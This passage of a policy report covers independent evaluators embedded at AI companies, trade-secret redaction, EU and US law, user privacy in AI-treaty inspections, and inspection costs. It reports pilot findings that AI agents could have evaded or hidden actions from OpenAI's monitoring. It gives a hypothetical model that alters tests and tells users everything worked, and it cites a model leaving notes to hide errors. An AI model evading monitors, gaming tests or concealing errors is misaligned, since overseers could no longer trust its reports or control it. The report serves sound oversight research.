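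Conversations with staff are especially sensitive. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may meet, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, it must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. A company can fairly object to an engineer's mistaken remark appearing in a public report, but an employee with a serious warning is unlikely to give it if the evaluators must tell her employer before they talk to her. Random interviews, like those proposed for data-centre staff, would protect her better.

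OpenAI must also approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. Countries that host arms control inspections have similar rights, such as the right to send home an inspector who breaks the rules. But OpenAI and Anthropic also choose which organisation inspects them, which neither superpower could do.

The companies have discussed having their own employees watch evaluators to stop trade secrets from leaking. In a pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, one researcher each from METR and Redwood worked under escort on company devices that never left the building, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They still found ways AI agents could have escaped monitoring, so a supervised assessment can be useful. But supervision lets the company see which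 leads the evaluators are following, and employees may speak less freely with a colleague listening. A log of the files that evaluators open would deter theft without putting an employee in every meeting, especially if the company could read the log only when it had grounds to suspect a leak.

Another proposal would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at a rival at the same time. The company fears that they will carry ideas to the rival, even unintentionally. OpenAI's protocols also provide for cooling-off periods. Such rules are hard on evaluators because few people can do this work. If a ban applied to whole organisations, nobody could compare companies from the inside, and a fault common to all of them would be harder to spot. A ban that applied only to individuals would do less damage. An organisation with 18 qualified people could keep six at each of three companies,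 and the three teams could compare methods without exchanging the companies' secrets. Apollo Research already restricts sensitive information to as few people as practical.

### Terms on what evaluators may publish

Redaction removes particular facts from a report, while a right of approval lets the company block the whole report. Under Apollo's terms, quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce's terms are broader, letting OpenAI request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information", which includes almost everything an embedded evaluator learns.

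Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A company may not want competitors to know how good its next model is. But one of the main arguments for embedded evaluators is that models can be dangerous before release, and the public will learn nothing from Transluce about that danger. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is supposed to be independent of management but isn't independent of OpenAI. The committee can also settle disputes over access and redactions if OpenAI's executives don't.

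Readers need to know when a company has removed something from what evaluators publish. In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators had no independent right to disclose the redactions. The agreements with Apollo and Transluce improve on these terms.

In a hypothetical set of 100 assessments, evaluators find a serious problem in 20, and companies redact the problem from ten of those reports. If readers can't tell where text is missing, 90 reports look clean, and one in nine of these hides a serious problem. Now suppose evaluators must mark every redaction, and companies also redact harmless trade secrets from 30 of the 80 reports that found nothing serious. Readers can then trust the 50 reports with no problem and no marks. They should be warier of the 40 with marks, because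 one in four of those hides something serious. If evaluators may also explain how a redaction affects their conclusions, readers can tell many of the 30 reports with harmless redactions from the ten that hide a serious problem.

Anthropic justified requiring its approval for new evaluators' reports by saying that the evaluators still have to learn how its models operate and that the two sides have to establish a working relationship. Inexperienced evaluators may well misunderstand what they see. A right to comment would deal with most such mistakes, because the company could point them out and the evaluator could correct them or print the company's objection beside the finding. A right of approval also lets the company suppress a correct report, so readers can't be much reassured by a favourable report if the company would have blocked an unfavourable one.

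A delay before publication is easier to defend. In the summer pilot, the evaluators discovered a flaw that could have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring system. Publishing the details at once might have helped someone exploit it. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed all the flaws affecting its working safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. A contract should therefore let the evaluator test the fixes and set a final date for publication, so that a company can't keep postponing it by leaving a flaw unfixed.

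An evaluator that depends on a company's fees might soften its findings to keep the client. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI provides computing, equipment and desks. But as the Hugging Face investigation showed, an evaluator may also soften its wording to keep its access to companies. Apollo Research does not let anyone with a financial interest in a company assess it. Goodfire's independence from OpenAI is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks its work looks much like contract work for OpenAI, and relays a report that OpenAI considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion, which Goodfire reportedly declined.

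### When the trade secret is the evidence

Evaluators can tolerate most redactions of secrets that have little to do with safety, such as customer lists. But the way a company trains its models is both valuable to competitors and important evidence of risk. To find out whether training encouraged a model to deceive, for example, Apollo Research wants evaluators to examine checkpoints, the tasks the model practised on, its recorded attempts, and the signals that rewarded it.

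Suppose a company trains a model to write software. A grading program gives the model a point whenever its code passes a set of tests. Evaluators look at 100,000 attempts and find that in 4,000 of them the model earned the point by altering the tests, then told the user that everything had worked. The training has rewarded the model for cheating and hiding it. The company spent a year building the grading program, so it wants to redact any description of the program.

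The evaluators could publish the conclusion and the figure of 4 per cent without helping a competitor much. Companies can choose to release this sort of finding. According to UA.News, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that advised later versions to hide errors. Without the redacted material, the public can't check whether the evaluators interpreted the attempts correctly. The figure alone also won't help other companies find the same fault in their own grading programs, if they have it.

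Evaluators could publish their conclusions and a list of what was left out, and give the evidence to a regulator in a confidential annex. This would be a better safeguard than sending the full report only to the company's own board, because a regulator can act against the company's wishes. It works only if the regulator has the legal powers to respond and staff who can understand the annex. The company also has to trust the regulator to keep the annex secret, which may be difficult if the regulator is foreign. States A and B have no common regulator, so they would have to create an international body to receive the annex.

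A neutral referee could decide disputes over individual passages. The company would explain how a competitor could use the passage, the evaluator would explain why readers need it, and the referee would choose the least damaging wording that still supports the finding. American courts sometimes appoint an outside expert, called a special master, to review documents that one side in a lawsuit wants to withhold. For AI reports, both sides would have to accept the referee in advance, and a deadline of perhaps two weeks would keep a dispute from holding up a report indefinitely. The hardest part would be finding someone who understands the training methods and has no stake in any AI company.

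The parties can also have the evidence checked without publishing it. A second evaluator could repeat the analysis on the company's premises, under the same duty of secrecy, and report whether it reached the same conclusion. The company shouldn't choose both evaluators, because two friendly ones might share a mistake or a reluctance to offend. For some narrower questions, the kind of protected machine described earlier could run the analysis and release only the answer.

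Redactions could also expire, since AI methods age quickly and a grading program worth keeping secret today may be obsolete in two years. When the evaluator publishes the redacted report, it could include a hash of the full text combined with a secret random number. Once the redactions expired, the evaluator would release the full text and the number, and anyone could check them against the hash.

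### What the law can compel

All of these arrangements depend on the company's consent. Under Transluce's contract, OpenAI decides whether to grant a request for more access. By contrast, Articles 91 and 92 of the European Union's AI Act let the European Commission demand documents from companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, test the models itself or appoint independent experts to test them, and request access to source code. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine a company that refuses or gives misleading answers. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with an annual turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

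In return, Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the Act to respect the company's trade secrets, explicitly including source code. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary for assessing a risk or exercising their powers. They must keep it secure and delete it once they no longer need it. Article 78 makes exceptions where EU trade secrets law permits disclosure, such as to expose wrongdoing in the public interest.

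Article 78 restricts what officials do with a secret but doesn't let a company withhold it from them. A company could still dispute whether a particular request was necessary. In the coding example, the evidence would be handled much as it is in the confidential annex, with a duty to hand it over and a penalty for refusing. Transluce has weaker rights of access than the Commission but a stronger commitment to publish what it sees. The public may learn less from an information request than from an embedded evaluator, because the request doesn't oblige the Commission to publish a detailed report.

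California's 2025 law on advanced AI lets a company redact trade secrets from the safety documents it has to publish. The company must describe the kind of information it removed and justify the removal, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and it must keep the full text for five years. An evaluator's contract could use almost the same wording.

Illinois has made audits a legal requirement, so a company can't simply refuse to be assessed or end the assessments when a report embarrasses it. How much outsiders learn still depends on the details that companies and evaluators argued about in the autumn. If the company chooses the auditor, selects the staff the auditor meets and redacts the report, a required audit may reveal no more than a voluntary one.

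States can also get evidence through lawsuits. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro. In such a case the state can ask a court to order the company to produce internal records, and the judge can limit who reads them. An embedded evaluator has no comparable power. If OpenAI broke its agreement with Transluce, Transluce could complain to the board's committee, tell the public, or sue, but it needs OpenAI's cooperation for the next assessment.

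## How to keep users' conversations out of inspectors' hands

To check an answer by re-running the model, inspectors need the request that produced it. A language model's answer also depends on the earlier part of the conversation, so checking one reply about headaches may require the whole exchange, including a medical report that the user uploaded an hour before. State B therefore has to keep its users' conversations so that state A can check the answers.

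B can't take the names out first. If B changed even one, the hash would no longer match the one that the network tap recorded, and the re-run might give a different answer.

### How many people a sample touches

Suppose B's site handles 100 million conversations a day and A's inspectors draw 10,000 of them at random. Each conversation then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of selection. For a person who has 1,000 conversations a year, the chance that inspectors draw at least one is

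1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5 per cent

If everyone used the service that much, it would have 36.5 million users, and the inspectors would draw conversations from about 3.5 million of them each year. They would draw long conversations more often than short ones, because a sound sample is weighted by the computing each piece of work used. Long conversations also tend to contain the most information about a person.

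With 300 draws a day, the same person's risk falls to 0.3 per cent a year, and the number of people affected falls to about 110,000 a year. Three hundred clean checks a day are more than enough for a limit of 10²⁶ operations, so A would have no good reason to ask for 10,000.

If only the computers in the sealed room read the sample, the 9.5 per cent is the chance that a machine reads one of the person's conversations. Inspectors would read a conversation themselves only when a check went wrong and nobody could explain the failure without reading it. If that happened once in 10,000 checks, they would read one conversation a day, and the chance that they read one of the person's conversations in a given year would be about 1 in 100,000. This assumes that only the verdict leaves the room.

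The archive exposes far more people than the sample does. B doesn't know which conversations A will draw, so it has to keep all of them until A has chosen.

### The ChatGPT logs

A copyright case in New York shows what can happen to such an archive. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other publishers brought similar cases. The Times and the other publishers wanted ChatGPT's records to find out how often it reproduced their articles.

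In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) says that the company normally erases a conversation within 30 days after the user deletes it. The order exempted large business and university customers and didn't affect firms with a "zero data retention" contract, because OpenAI never stores their requests. The duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, but a month later OpenAI still held some from April to September.

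The publishers also wanted to see a sample of conversations. They first proposed 1.4 billion, then asked for 120 million, and finally accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. According to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025), these were a random sample of consumers' conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI removed identifying details and wanted to search the sample and hand over only the conversations related to the publishers' work, but the publishers demanded all 20 million.

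In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) objected that the users had nothing to do with the lawsuit and that more than 99.99 per cent of the conversations were irrelevant to the claim of copying. The publishers had estimated that 0.001 to 0.006 per cent of the 20 million conversations, or 200 to 1,200, would contain their content, but they denied that this made the others irrelevant.

Wang sided with the publishers, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026. The lawyer Andrew Lee explains the reasoning in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026). Conversations that copy none of the publishers' articles can still show whether ChatGPT competes with newspapers, which matters to OpenAI's fair-use defence. Stein accepted that users had a sincere interest in privacy, but thought that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and the court's confidentiality order protected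 it well enough. He also distinguished users, who had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily, from people whose phones had been tapped.

OpenAI complied, with controls to stop the publishers' side from copying or printing irrelevant material. In March 2026 Wang ordered it to produce another 88 million records that predated its filter against copying (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*). In July the publishers asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting conversations and concealing its search tools (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). OpenAI denied breaking the preservation order (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). The sanctions request still appeared to be open in November, when the publishers were also waiting for a ruling on their main claims (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes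 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

The publishers' lawyers had to read the text to find copying, but inspectors who only want to know which model ran don't need to read it. The case still shows that promises to delete data can fail. OpenAI had promised its users deletion within 30 days, and a court overrode that promise for reasons that had nothing to do with those users. After Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the 20 million conversations, other plaintiffs in the litigation demanded to inspect them too. If A and B agree to a deletion date, B has to pass a law that binds its own courts and police to it, or the inspection archive will attract the same demands.

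### What removing names does and does not protect

Removing names, addresses and telephone numbers stops a reader from recognising someone at a glance and stops a thief from searching the archive for a person by name.

Removing users' names from conversations leaves other details that can identify them. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 people, with numbers in place of their names. Reporters from The New York Times soon identified one of them, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, from her searches. A conversation with a chatbot usually reveals more than a search. If a user mentions that she is the only vet in a small town and asks about her divorce, her neighbours could identify her without her name.

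Some information is also secret no matter who wrote it. In a letter to the judge, OpenAI (2025) said that its process was not designed to remove confidential source code, trading strategies, medical details or financial information. This limitation is real, although OpenAI was arguing its own side of the case. The law firm Anderson Kill also says it is unclear how effective the process is.

Companies can also remove too much. Ten days after Stein's ruling, Wang called the amount OpenAI had blacked out of the sample "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to redo the work and remove less (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026, *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says*). In an inspection, B should remove names only when a person has to look at a conversation after a failed check, because the sealed machine needs the original.

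### Delete early and let only machines read

The first safeguard is for B to store fewer conversations. B's archive grows to 3 billion conversations if A draws its sample once every 30 days, but it holds only about 200 million if A draws every day and B deletes the conversations that weren't drawn within another day. A keeps the hashes, and B keeps the drawn conversations only until their checks are finished. The drawback is that A can't go back to a conversation from March if it becomes suspicious in June.

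In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, Ryan Kriger of the University of Vermont made the general case for short retention, saying that a company that cared about privacy wouldn't collect so much in the first place. But a re-run needs at least a day's storage, which would break a zero-retention contract. If the treaty exempted customers with such contracts, B could run forbidden work under their names. OpenAI also plans to encrypt users' messages so that even its own staff can't read them, so B might have nothing to give the sealed room. For these services, B would need another kind of evidence, such as a chip's attestation or a zero-knowledge proof. Otherwise, users would lose a protection they now have.

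The second safeguard is to restrict the machine that reads the sample. Under the rule for A and B, it needs to report only whether an approved model produced the answer, not what the conversation was about. B's computer in the room can refuse to run any program whose hash isn't on an agreed list, so A can't add a question about, say, B's naval officers without B's consent.

### Leave some conversations out

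The states could also exclude conversations with doctors, lawyers, journalists or members of parliament from inspection. It is safer to exclude whole services, such as one that B runs only for hospitals, and limit their size than to have a machine sort conversations by content. The machine would have to read them first, and B could disguise forbidden work as medical advice. If excluded services used 1 per cent of the site, their 1,000 chips would take about eight years to reach a limit of 10²⁶ operations, but only 29 days to reach 10²⁴, so A could hardly accept the exclusion under the low limit.

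B could reduce the conflict by letting the machine check which model answered the hospital's requests while forbidding any analysis of the content of those requests. This would protect patients from a curious inspector, but not from a leak if the sealed room failed.

### Report totals instead of conversations

Some rules concern what people use a model for. If A and B banned help with cyberattacks, for example, inspectors would want to know how often users asked for such help and how often the model provided it, which they could learn from totals.

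An early example is Clio, which Anthropic described in December 2024. It lets the company's staff study how people use its model Claude without reading their conversations. Claude summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and Claude gives each group a title such as "fixing errors in a website". The system drops groups with too few users, then checks the remaining titles for private information before staff see them.

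Anthropic has since used Clio to report regularly on the kinds of work people do with Claude. OpenAI published a comparable study of ChatGPT in September 2025, in which software sorted messages into topics. The newspapers then cited that study in court, arguing that the 14 to 24 per cent of conversations in which users sought information were relevant to their case. OpenAI replied that asking how to poach an egg has nothing to do with news articles.

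In an inspection, the sealed room would have to sort conversations by topic using software that both sides had read, because B's own model might give forbidden work a harmless title. A random sample of conversations would be enough. If 2 per cent of a sample of 10,000 fall under one topic, the true share is very probably between 1.7 and 2.3 per cent.

A minimum group size can fail against a determined spy. Suppose the system reports a topic only if at least 50 people raised it, and A wants to know whether a certain minister has asked about a rare disease. A's agents open 49 accounts and ask about the disease from each. If the topic appears in the report, at least one other person has asked about it, and A may be able to guess who. In 2025 researchers at Google published Urania, a system similar to Clio that uses differential privacy to guard against this kind of inference.

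### Add noise to the count

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues defined in 2006, limits how much a published result can reveal about any one person, whatever else the reader knows. A procedure *M* has this property if

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

*D* and *D′* are any two sets of records that differ only in one person's data, *S* is any set of possible results, and Pr means probability. ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. At ε = 0, the result would be equally likely with or without the person's data, so it would be useless. At ε = 1, adding or removing the person's data can make a result at most e (about 2.7) times as likely.

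Suppose 1,204 people asked B's model for help with a cyberattack in one month. To release this count at ε = 1, the sealed room adds a random number from the Laplace distribution, in which the chance of an error falls by a factor of e each time the error grows by one. It might publish 1,206. The published figure will be within 3 of the truth 95 per cent of the time, so A learns almost exactly how common such requests are. But if A already thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the minister was among those people, the figure can raise that to at most 73 per cent.

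The room has to count people rather than conversations, because if one person could add 1,000 to the total, the noise would have to be 1,000 times as large. Repeating the count also weakens the protection, because the epsilons add up. Twelve monthly counts at ε = 1 give a total ε of 12, which guarantees almost nothing to someone who appears every month. To keep the year's total ε at 1, each month's noise must be twelve times as large. The error would then usually be below 36, which is only 3 per cent of the count.

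Neither state may learn the random number outside the room, because it could then subtract that number from the result and recover the true count. Since the noise hides any one person's effect on the count, A can't use the result to find a single forbidden answer, so the method suits rules about how common something is. It doesn't protect the underlying archive or hide from A how busy B's service is.

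### What European law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would apply to B's service if B offered it to people in the EU, even from a site outside it. Whoever keeps and checks the conversations needs a legal basis under Article 6. Consent would be a poor basis, because B could run forbidden work through the accounts of people who had refused. A legal duty would be better, but under the GDPR it must come from EU law or the law of a member state, so a treaty between two outside states wouldn't create one. Without such a duty, the company would have to show that its legitimate interest in being inspected outweighed its users' interests.

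Article 5 requires the company to use the data only for its stated purpose, collect no more than it needs, and delete the data once that purpose is served. Article 9 generally forbids processing data about health, religion, political opinions or sex life unless a specific exception applies, such as a law that serves a substantial public interest. Conversations are full of such data. Article 35 would also require the company to assess the risks before it started. If A's government demanded data from a company in the EU, Article 48 would normally require the demand to be based on an international agreement.

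Data protection law still covers B's archive after names are replaced with codes, because B could still work out who wrote what. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data that is personal for one holder might not count as personal for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. Under that ruling, hashes made with secret random numbers would probably not count as personal data when A holds them.

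The court has set strict limits on laws that require companies to keep records on everyone. In 2014 it struck down a directive that made telephone and internet companies store details of who contacted whom for six months to two years, even though the directive didn't cover what people said. Later rulings allowed general retention of such details for a limited time when national security is seriously threatened. A scheme that stored the content of every conversation for months would be hard to defend, but one that deleted almost all of it within two days would have a better chance.

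### When inspection becomes surveillance

A regime built to enforce rules on AI could become a way to watch the people who use it. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without restraint could "centralize information and power". The danger comes from B's government as much as from A's. Once a treaty obliges B to store every conversation, B's police will want to search the archive for dissidents. The two states' suspicion of each other protects their military secrets, but it doesn't protect their citizens from such searches, because A has no particular reason to object and could even agree with B to widen them.

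Companies already hold many of their users' conversations, and OpenAI plans to scan automatically for serious misuse and have a small team read the worst cases. A machine that checks one conversation in 10,000 adds little to that scanning and review. Requiring companies to keep conversations that users have deleted is a bigger change, and so is having a foreign government's computer present.

Baker and colleagues propose inspecting only the largest users of chips, analysing data confidentially, and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. The approval requirement matters for users because a device that could both read and block their requests could be used for censorship. A and B could also agree that neither state may choose whose conversations to check. Their computers would draw the sample by combining two random numbers, one from each side. The treaty could also forbid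 any other use of the archive and expire after five years unless both legislatures renewed it.

Users need someone to act for them, such as a data protection authority independent of both governments. It could inspect the sealed room, stop the draws if the program changed, and publish the number of conversations checked by machines and the number read by people. If B has no independent courts or regulators, its users can't rely on these legal limits, and early deletion is their main protection. A can test whether B deletes conversations by asking in the sealed room for a few that B should already have erased, though B could deny having them.

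## What inspection costs and who pays

If an hour on one AI chip is worth $2, the 100,000 chips at state B's site provide about $1.75 billion worth of computing a year. The $2 is an assumption, since rental prices vary with the type of chip and the length of the contract. At that price, an inspection that uses 1 per cent of the site's computing costs B $17.5 million a year, not including inspectors' pay.

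The inspected party, B, bears most of the burden. It loses computing capacity, waits when a check holds up its work, and suffers the harm if a secret leaks. It also pays its own staff. State A pays its inspectors and buys the computers they bring. The two states can share the cost of equipment fitted to the site. Anyone can pay for research, and the results serve every site.

### What nuclear and chemical inspectors spend

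The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) plans to spend €171.4 million on nuclear verification in 2026 and the same in 2027. This is 39 per cent of its operating budget, according to the IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025). The agency lists another €51 million of verification work and equipment for 2026 that it can fund only if states give extra money. Across the whole agency, staff account for 74 per cent of the operating budget, and equipment and travel for about 4 per cent each.

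In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 nuclear plants and other places. Its yearly budget, which also covers laboratories and analysts at headquarters, works out to roughly €57,000 per activity.

The chemical weapons inspectorate is smaller. OPCW (2025) sets its 2026 budget at €82.9 million, including €33.2 million for verification, and approves 210 inspections of chemical plants. If those inspections used the whole verification budget, each would cost about €158,000. The real average must be lower, because that budget also pays for checks on chemical weapons and the plants that made them.

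Before the pandemic, the inspectors visited 241 chemical plants a year, and India (2025) urged the organisation to return to that number in 2027. India had earlier argued that even a frozen budget could pay for 241 visits in 2026. The approved number is 13 per cent lower, which lowers a plant's average chance of a visit by the same proportion. Even if negotiators carefully work out how much detection a treaty needs, a budget committee can reduce that level years later.

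Inflation can have the same effect without anyone deciding on fewer visits. The IAEA had planned to raise its budget by 3.8 per cent a year to keep up with prices, but its members agreed to leave the total unchanged, which removed €51 million over two years. G-77 (2026), speaking for a large group of developing countries and China, pointed out that skipping the adjustment again in 2027 means another 3.8 per cent reduction. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* (2026) warns that repeated freezes are real cuts, and that inspectors will probably need more money because the amount of nuclear material they watch keeps growing. After ten years of 3.8 per cent inflation, an unchanged budget would buy 31 per cent less. An AI treaty could avoid this by tying the inspectors' budget to prices and to the number of declared chips.

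These budgets cover only what the inspectorates spend, not what inspection costs the plants. For AI, the cost to the owners of inspected sites could be much larger. A year of computing at B's site is worth about ten times the IAEA's verification budget, so slowing ten such sites by 1 per cent for a year would cost their owners about as much as that budget.

### What the AI estimates cover

Cankaya and colleagues describe a gateway that hashes all the traffic entering and leaving a data centre. They expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with the parts costing less than the staff. They don't give a sum of money.

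The technical figures suggest that hashing is cheap. In the worst case considered, a site of 100,000 chips sends out about 320 gigabits a second. A programmable chip that costs about $4,000 could hash 410 gigabits a second using roughly an eighth of its circuits. Most of the expense would come from designing, installing and guarding the equipment around it.

Storage is the only large item that Cankaya and colleagues price. To keep a year of the site's answers in the most wasteful format, B would need 45,000 hard drives at about €500 each, or €22.5 million. They put this at under 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre, though the €22.5 million excludes electricity and the machines that hold the drives. If B deleted almost everything within two days to protect its users, it would need only about €125,000 of drives.

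Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification without pricing them, but they do indicate which ones need new hardware.

| Layer | What it needs | Likely main expense |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside the chips | Perhaps new chips, if the existing ones are insecure | Chips |
| Network taps | Devices that B can add to existing chips, though the strongest versions need redesigned parts beside the chips | Installation |
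| Power meters and other sensors | Devices that B can add, and probably a separate trusted group of computers | The trusted computers and their guards |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence (three layers) | No new hardware at the site | Staff |

The cost in the first row depends heavily on timing. Assuming a round $30,000 per chip, replacing all of B's chips at once would cost $3 billion. If B waited until it was buying new chips anyway, the security features might add little to the price. Ansari describes a proposed meter that would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100's area. But he also cites an estimate that chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them.

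Nobody appears to have published a price for equipping and guarding a whole site of 100,000 chips, and the pilots on one rack or two servers are too small to base an estimate on. The cost of the remaining research is also unclear. Baker and colleagues list the work still to be done without giving costs, but suggest that AI safety institutes, philanthropists and DARPA, the US military's research agency, could fund it.

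### A budget for state B's site

The first-year budget below therefore mixes published figures with assumptions. It counts one euro as one dollar, as the IAEA does when it plans its own budget. It includes 30 inspectors, the number of Americans allowed to live beside the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk.

| Cost | Assumption | B pays ($ million) | A pays ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost computing | Checks slow the site by 1% | 17.5 | 0 |
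| Storage | A year of answers in the most wasteful format | 22.5 | 0 |
| Guarded room | 1,000 chips, half from each state | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Taps, cameras, seals and walls | $20 million, shared equally | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Staff | 30 people on each side at $300,000 each | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| **Total** | | **67.8** | **27.8** |

The total is about $96 million, or 5.5 per cent of the value of the site's computing. B pays 71 per cent of the total. Because the agreement is mutual, each state would pay about $68 million as host and $28 million as inspector.

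The $20 million for equipment is the weakest figure because it is invented. If the equipment actually cost $100 million, the first-year total would rise to $176 million, but B and A would not have to buy most of the equipment again in the second year.

The budget could also be much smaller. The room needs 1,000 chips only to re-run steps of a large training run. A single server with eight chips would be enough to check a model's answers to users, and its computing would cost about $140,000 a year. Using that server and early deletion would reduce the total to $56 million.

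### When delay costs more than checking

If B had to switch off the whole site for a week while engineers fitted the taps, it would lose computing worth $34 million, almost twice the loss from a 1 per cent slowdown lasting all year. A 20-day stoppage would cost as much as everything in the table.

This comparison depends partly on the price of computing, as the next table shows.

| Price of a chip-hour | Whole inspection budget | One week's stoppage | Stoppage that costs as much as the budget |
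|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $78 million | $17 million | 33 days |
| $2 | $96 million | $34 million | 20 days |
| $4 | $131 million | $67 million | 14 days |

A week is 1.9 per cent of a year, so stopping the chips for a week costs as much as slowing them by 1.9 per cent all year, whatever the price of a chip-hour. If the inspection equipment slowed the site by 10 per cent, about what protected chips lose in training, the budget would rise to $253 million, and B would have to stop for 53 days to lose that much. A designer should therefore reduce a heavy slowdown first, and deal with delay once the equipment slows the chips only slightly.

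Fitting the taps in one tenth of the site at a time would let B keep serving its users, but B would lose the same total hours of computing if each part still had to stop for a week. B would save money by fitting the taps during repairs that were going to stop those chips anyway.

If inspection instead delays a new model, the chips can keep running the old one, so B's company loses only the extra income the new model would have brought. Over two months, that loss exceeds the whole $96 million budget if the new model would have earned more than an extra $1.6 million a day. The loss would be $300 million at an extra $5 million a day, and $30 million at an extra $500,000 a day.

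These sums probably overstate the loss. Some customers will only delay their purchase, and fewer will leave for A's companies if those companies have to wait just as long. The company would also have spent part of the two months on its own tests. For a leading model, though, delay could easily be the largest cost of inspection.

The states could give inspectors a deadline, such as ten days to check that the model is the one that passed its tests. But if the model could go ahead automatically once the time ran out, B might withhold evidence until then. The countdown should pause whenever the inspectors are waiting for B.

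### The cost of a leak

The budget leaves out the cost of leaks because nobody can reliably estimate how likely they are or how much damage they would do. The five-week training run described earlier would use about $170 million worth of computing, which is roughly what a thief would save by copying the weights instead of repeating the run. The owner could lose far more if a rival used the copy to take its customers.

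Suppose a leak would cost B $5 billion and inspection adds a 1 per cent chance of one each year. B's average loss is then $50 million a year, more than half of the inspection budget. A cheaper design that doubled this chance would have to save more than $50 million a year to be worthwhile. B would carry the risk alone if the inspectorate accepted no liability, which is the rule for chemical inspections.

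Inspectorates also have to pay to protect the information they hold. In its 2026 budget, the OPCW set aside €1.75 million, about 2 per cent of the total, for a special fund for computer and building security. Part of the work follows from a break-in by demonstrators at its headquarters in December 2021. An inspectorate that held evidence about AI models would probably need to spend a larger share of its budget on security.

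An average loss in dollars means little for military secrets. If B thinks a leak could make it lose a war, it won't accept the risk in exchange for cheaper equipment.

### How to make inspection cheaper

Checking only a sample of answers already removes most of the cost. Re-running one 1,000-token answer on a trillion-weight model takes about five seconds on one chip, so the computing for 300 checks a day costs less than a dollar, and 10,000 checks would cost about $28. The inspectors' salaries and the guards on the room cost thousands of times as much as the computing, so A would save almost nothing by drawing fewer answers, and the good reason to do so is to protect users' privacy.

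Checks on training cost much more, but B can reduce the expense by choosing well how often it saves snapshots. In the earlier example, B saved the model's state at every hundredth step. The drives would cost $500,000, but B would have to repeat $12.5 million of work to prepare 300 steps for checking. If B saved every twentieth step instead, the drives would cost $2.5 million and the repeated work another $2.5 million. The total would fall from $13 million to $5 million, and B could reuse the drives for its next run.

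The IAEA saves money by concentrating on the quickest ways to make a bomb. According to its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), analysts work out each route a state could take and how long it would need. They class a route as near-term if it takes two years or less and long-term if it takes five or more. The shorter routes, and those that involve the most sensitive material, get more inspections. For almost all the states where the agency has used its revised method, the expected number of field visits stayed the same or fell.

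A could treat B in the same way. Under a limit of 10²⁶ operations, a small group of hidden chips would need years to break the rule, so A could check small groups only occasionally and spend its money on large ones. A couldn't save much under a limit of 10²⁴, which a small group could break much sooner.

The agency also tries to answer several questions on one visit. Similarly, one team could count B's chips and send the signed result to a treaty body, a domestic regulator and a foreign market's regulator. It should not send them the underlying evidence, because each additional recipient could leak it.

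Some of the equipment has commercial uses that could cover part of its cost. Stock exchanges already buy network taps, and customers who want privacy pay for protected chips. Verification might also bring in revenue. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could check how buyers use exported AI chips, it could replace some bans on whole countries with narrower rules, which would let American companies sell more. The buyer would have to accept the checks, and the US government would have to trust them.

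Preparing early probably saves the most money. The IAEA works with designers of new kinds of nuclear plant so that the designs leave room for inspection equipment. B could likewise put optical splitters and spare cable routes into a new data centre. Suppose this costs $5 million during construction, while adding them later costs $39 million, made up of the same $5 million plus a week's stoppage. B should then prepare if it thinks the chance of ever needing them is more than 13 per cent. Preparing gives nothing away, because the splitters can stay unused until there is an agreement.

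### What a cheap check is worth

The cheapest checks work with existing chips, don't slow them down and need few extra staff. Billing records and a power meter for the whole site meet all these conditions. Ansari rates billing records as usable now. But B's government can order a company to falsify its bills, and a power meter could miss the work of thousands of chips.

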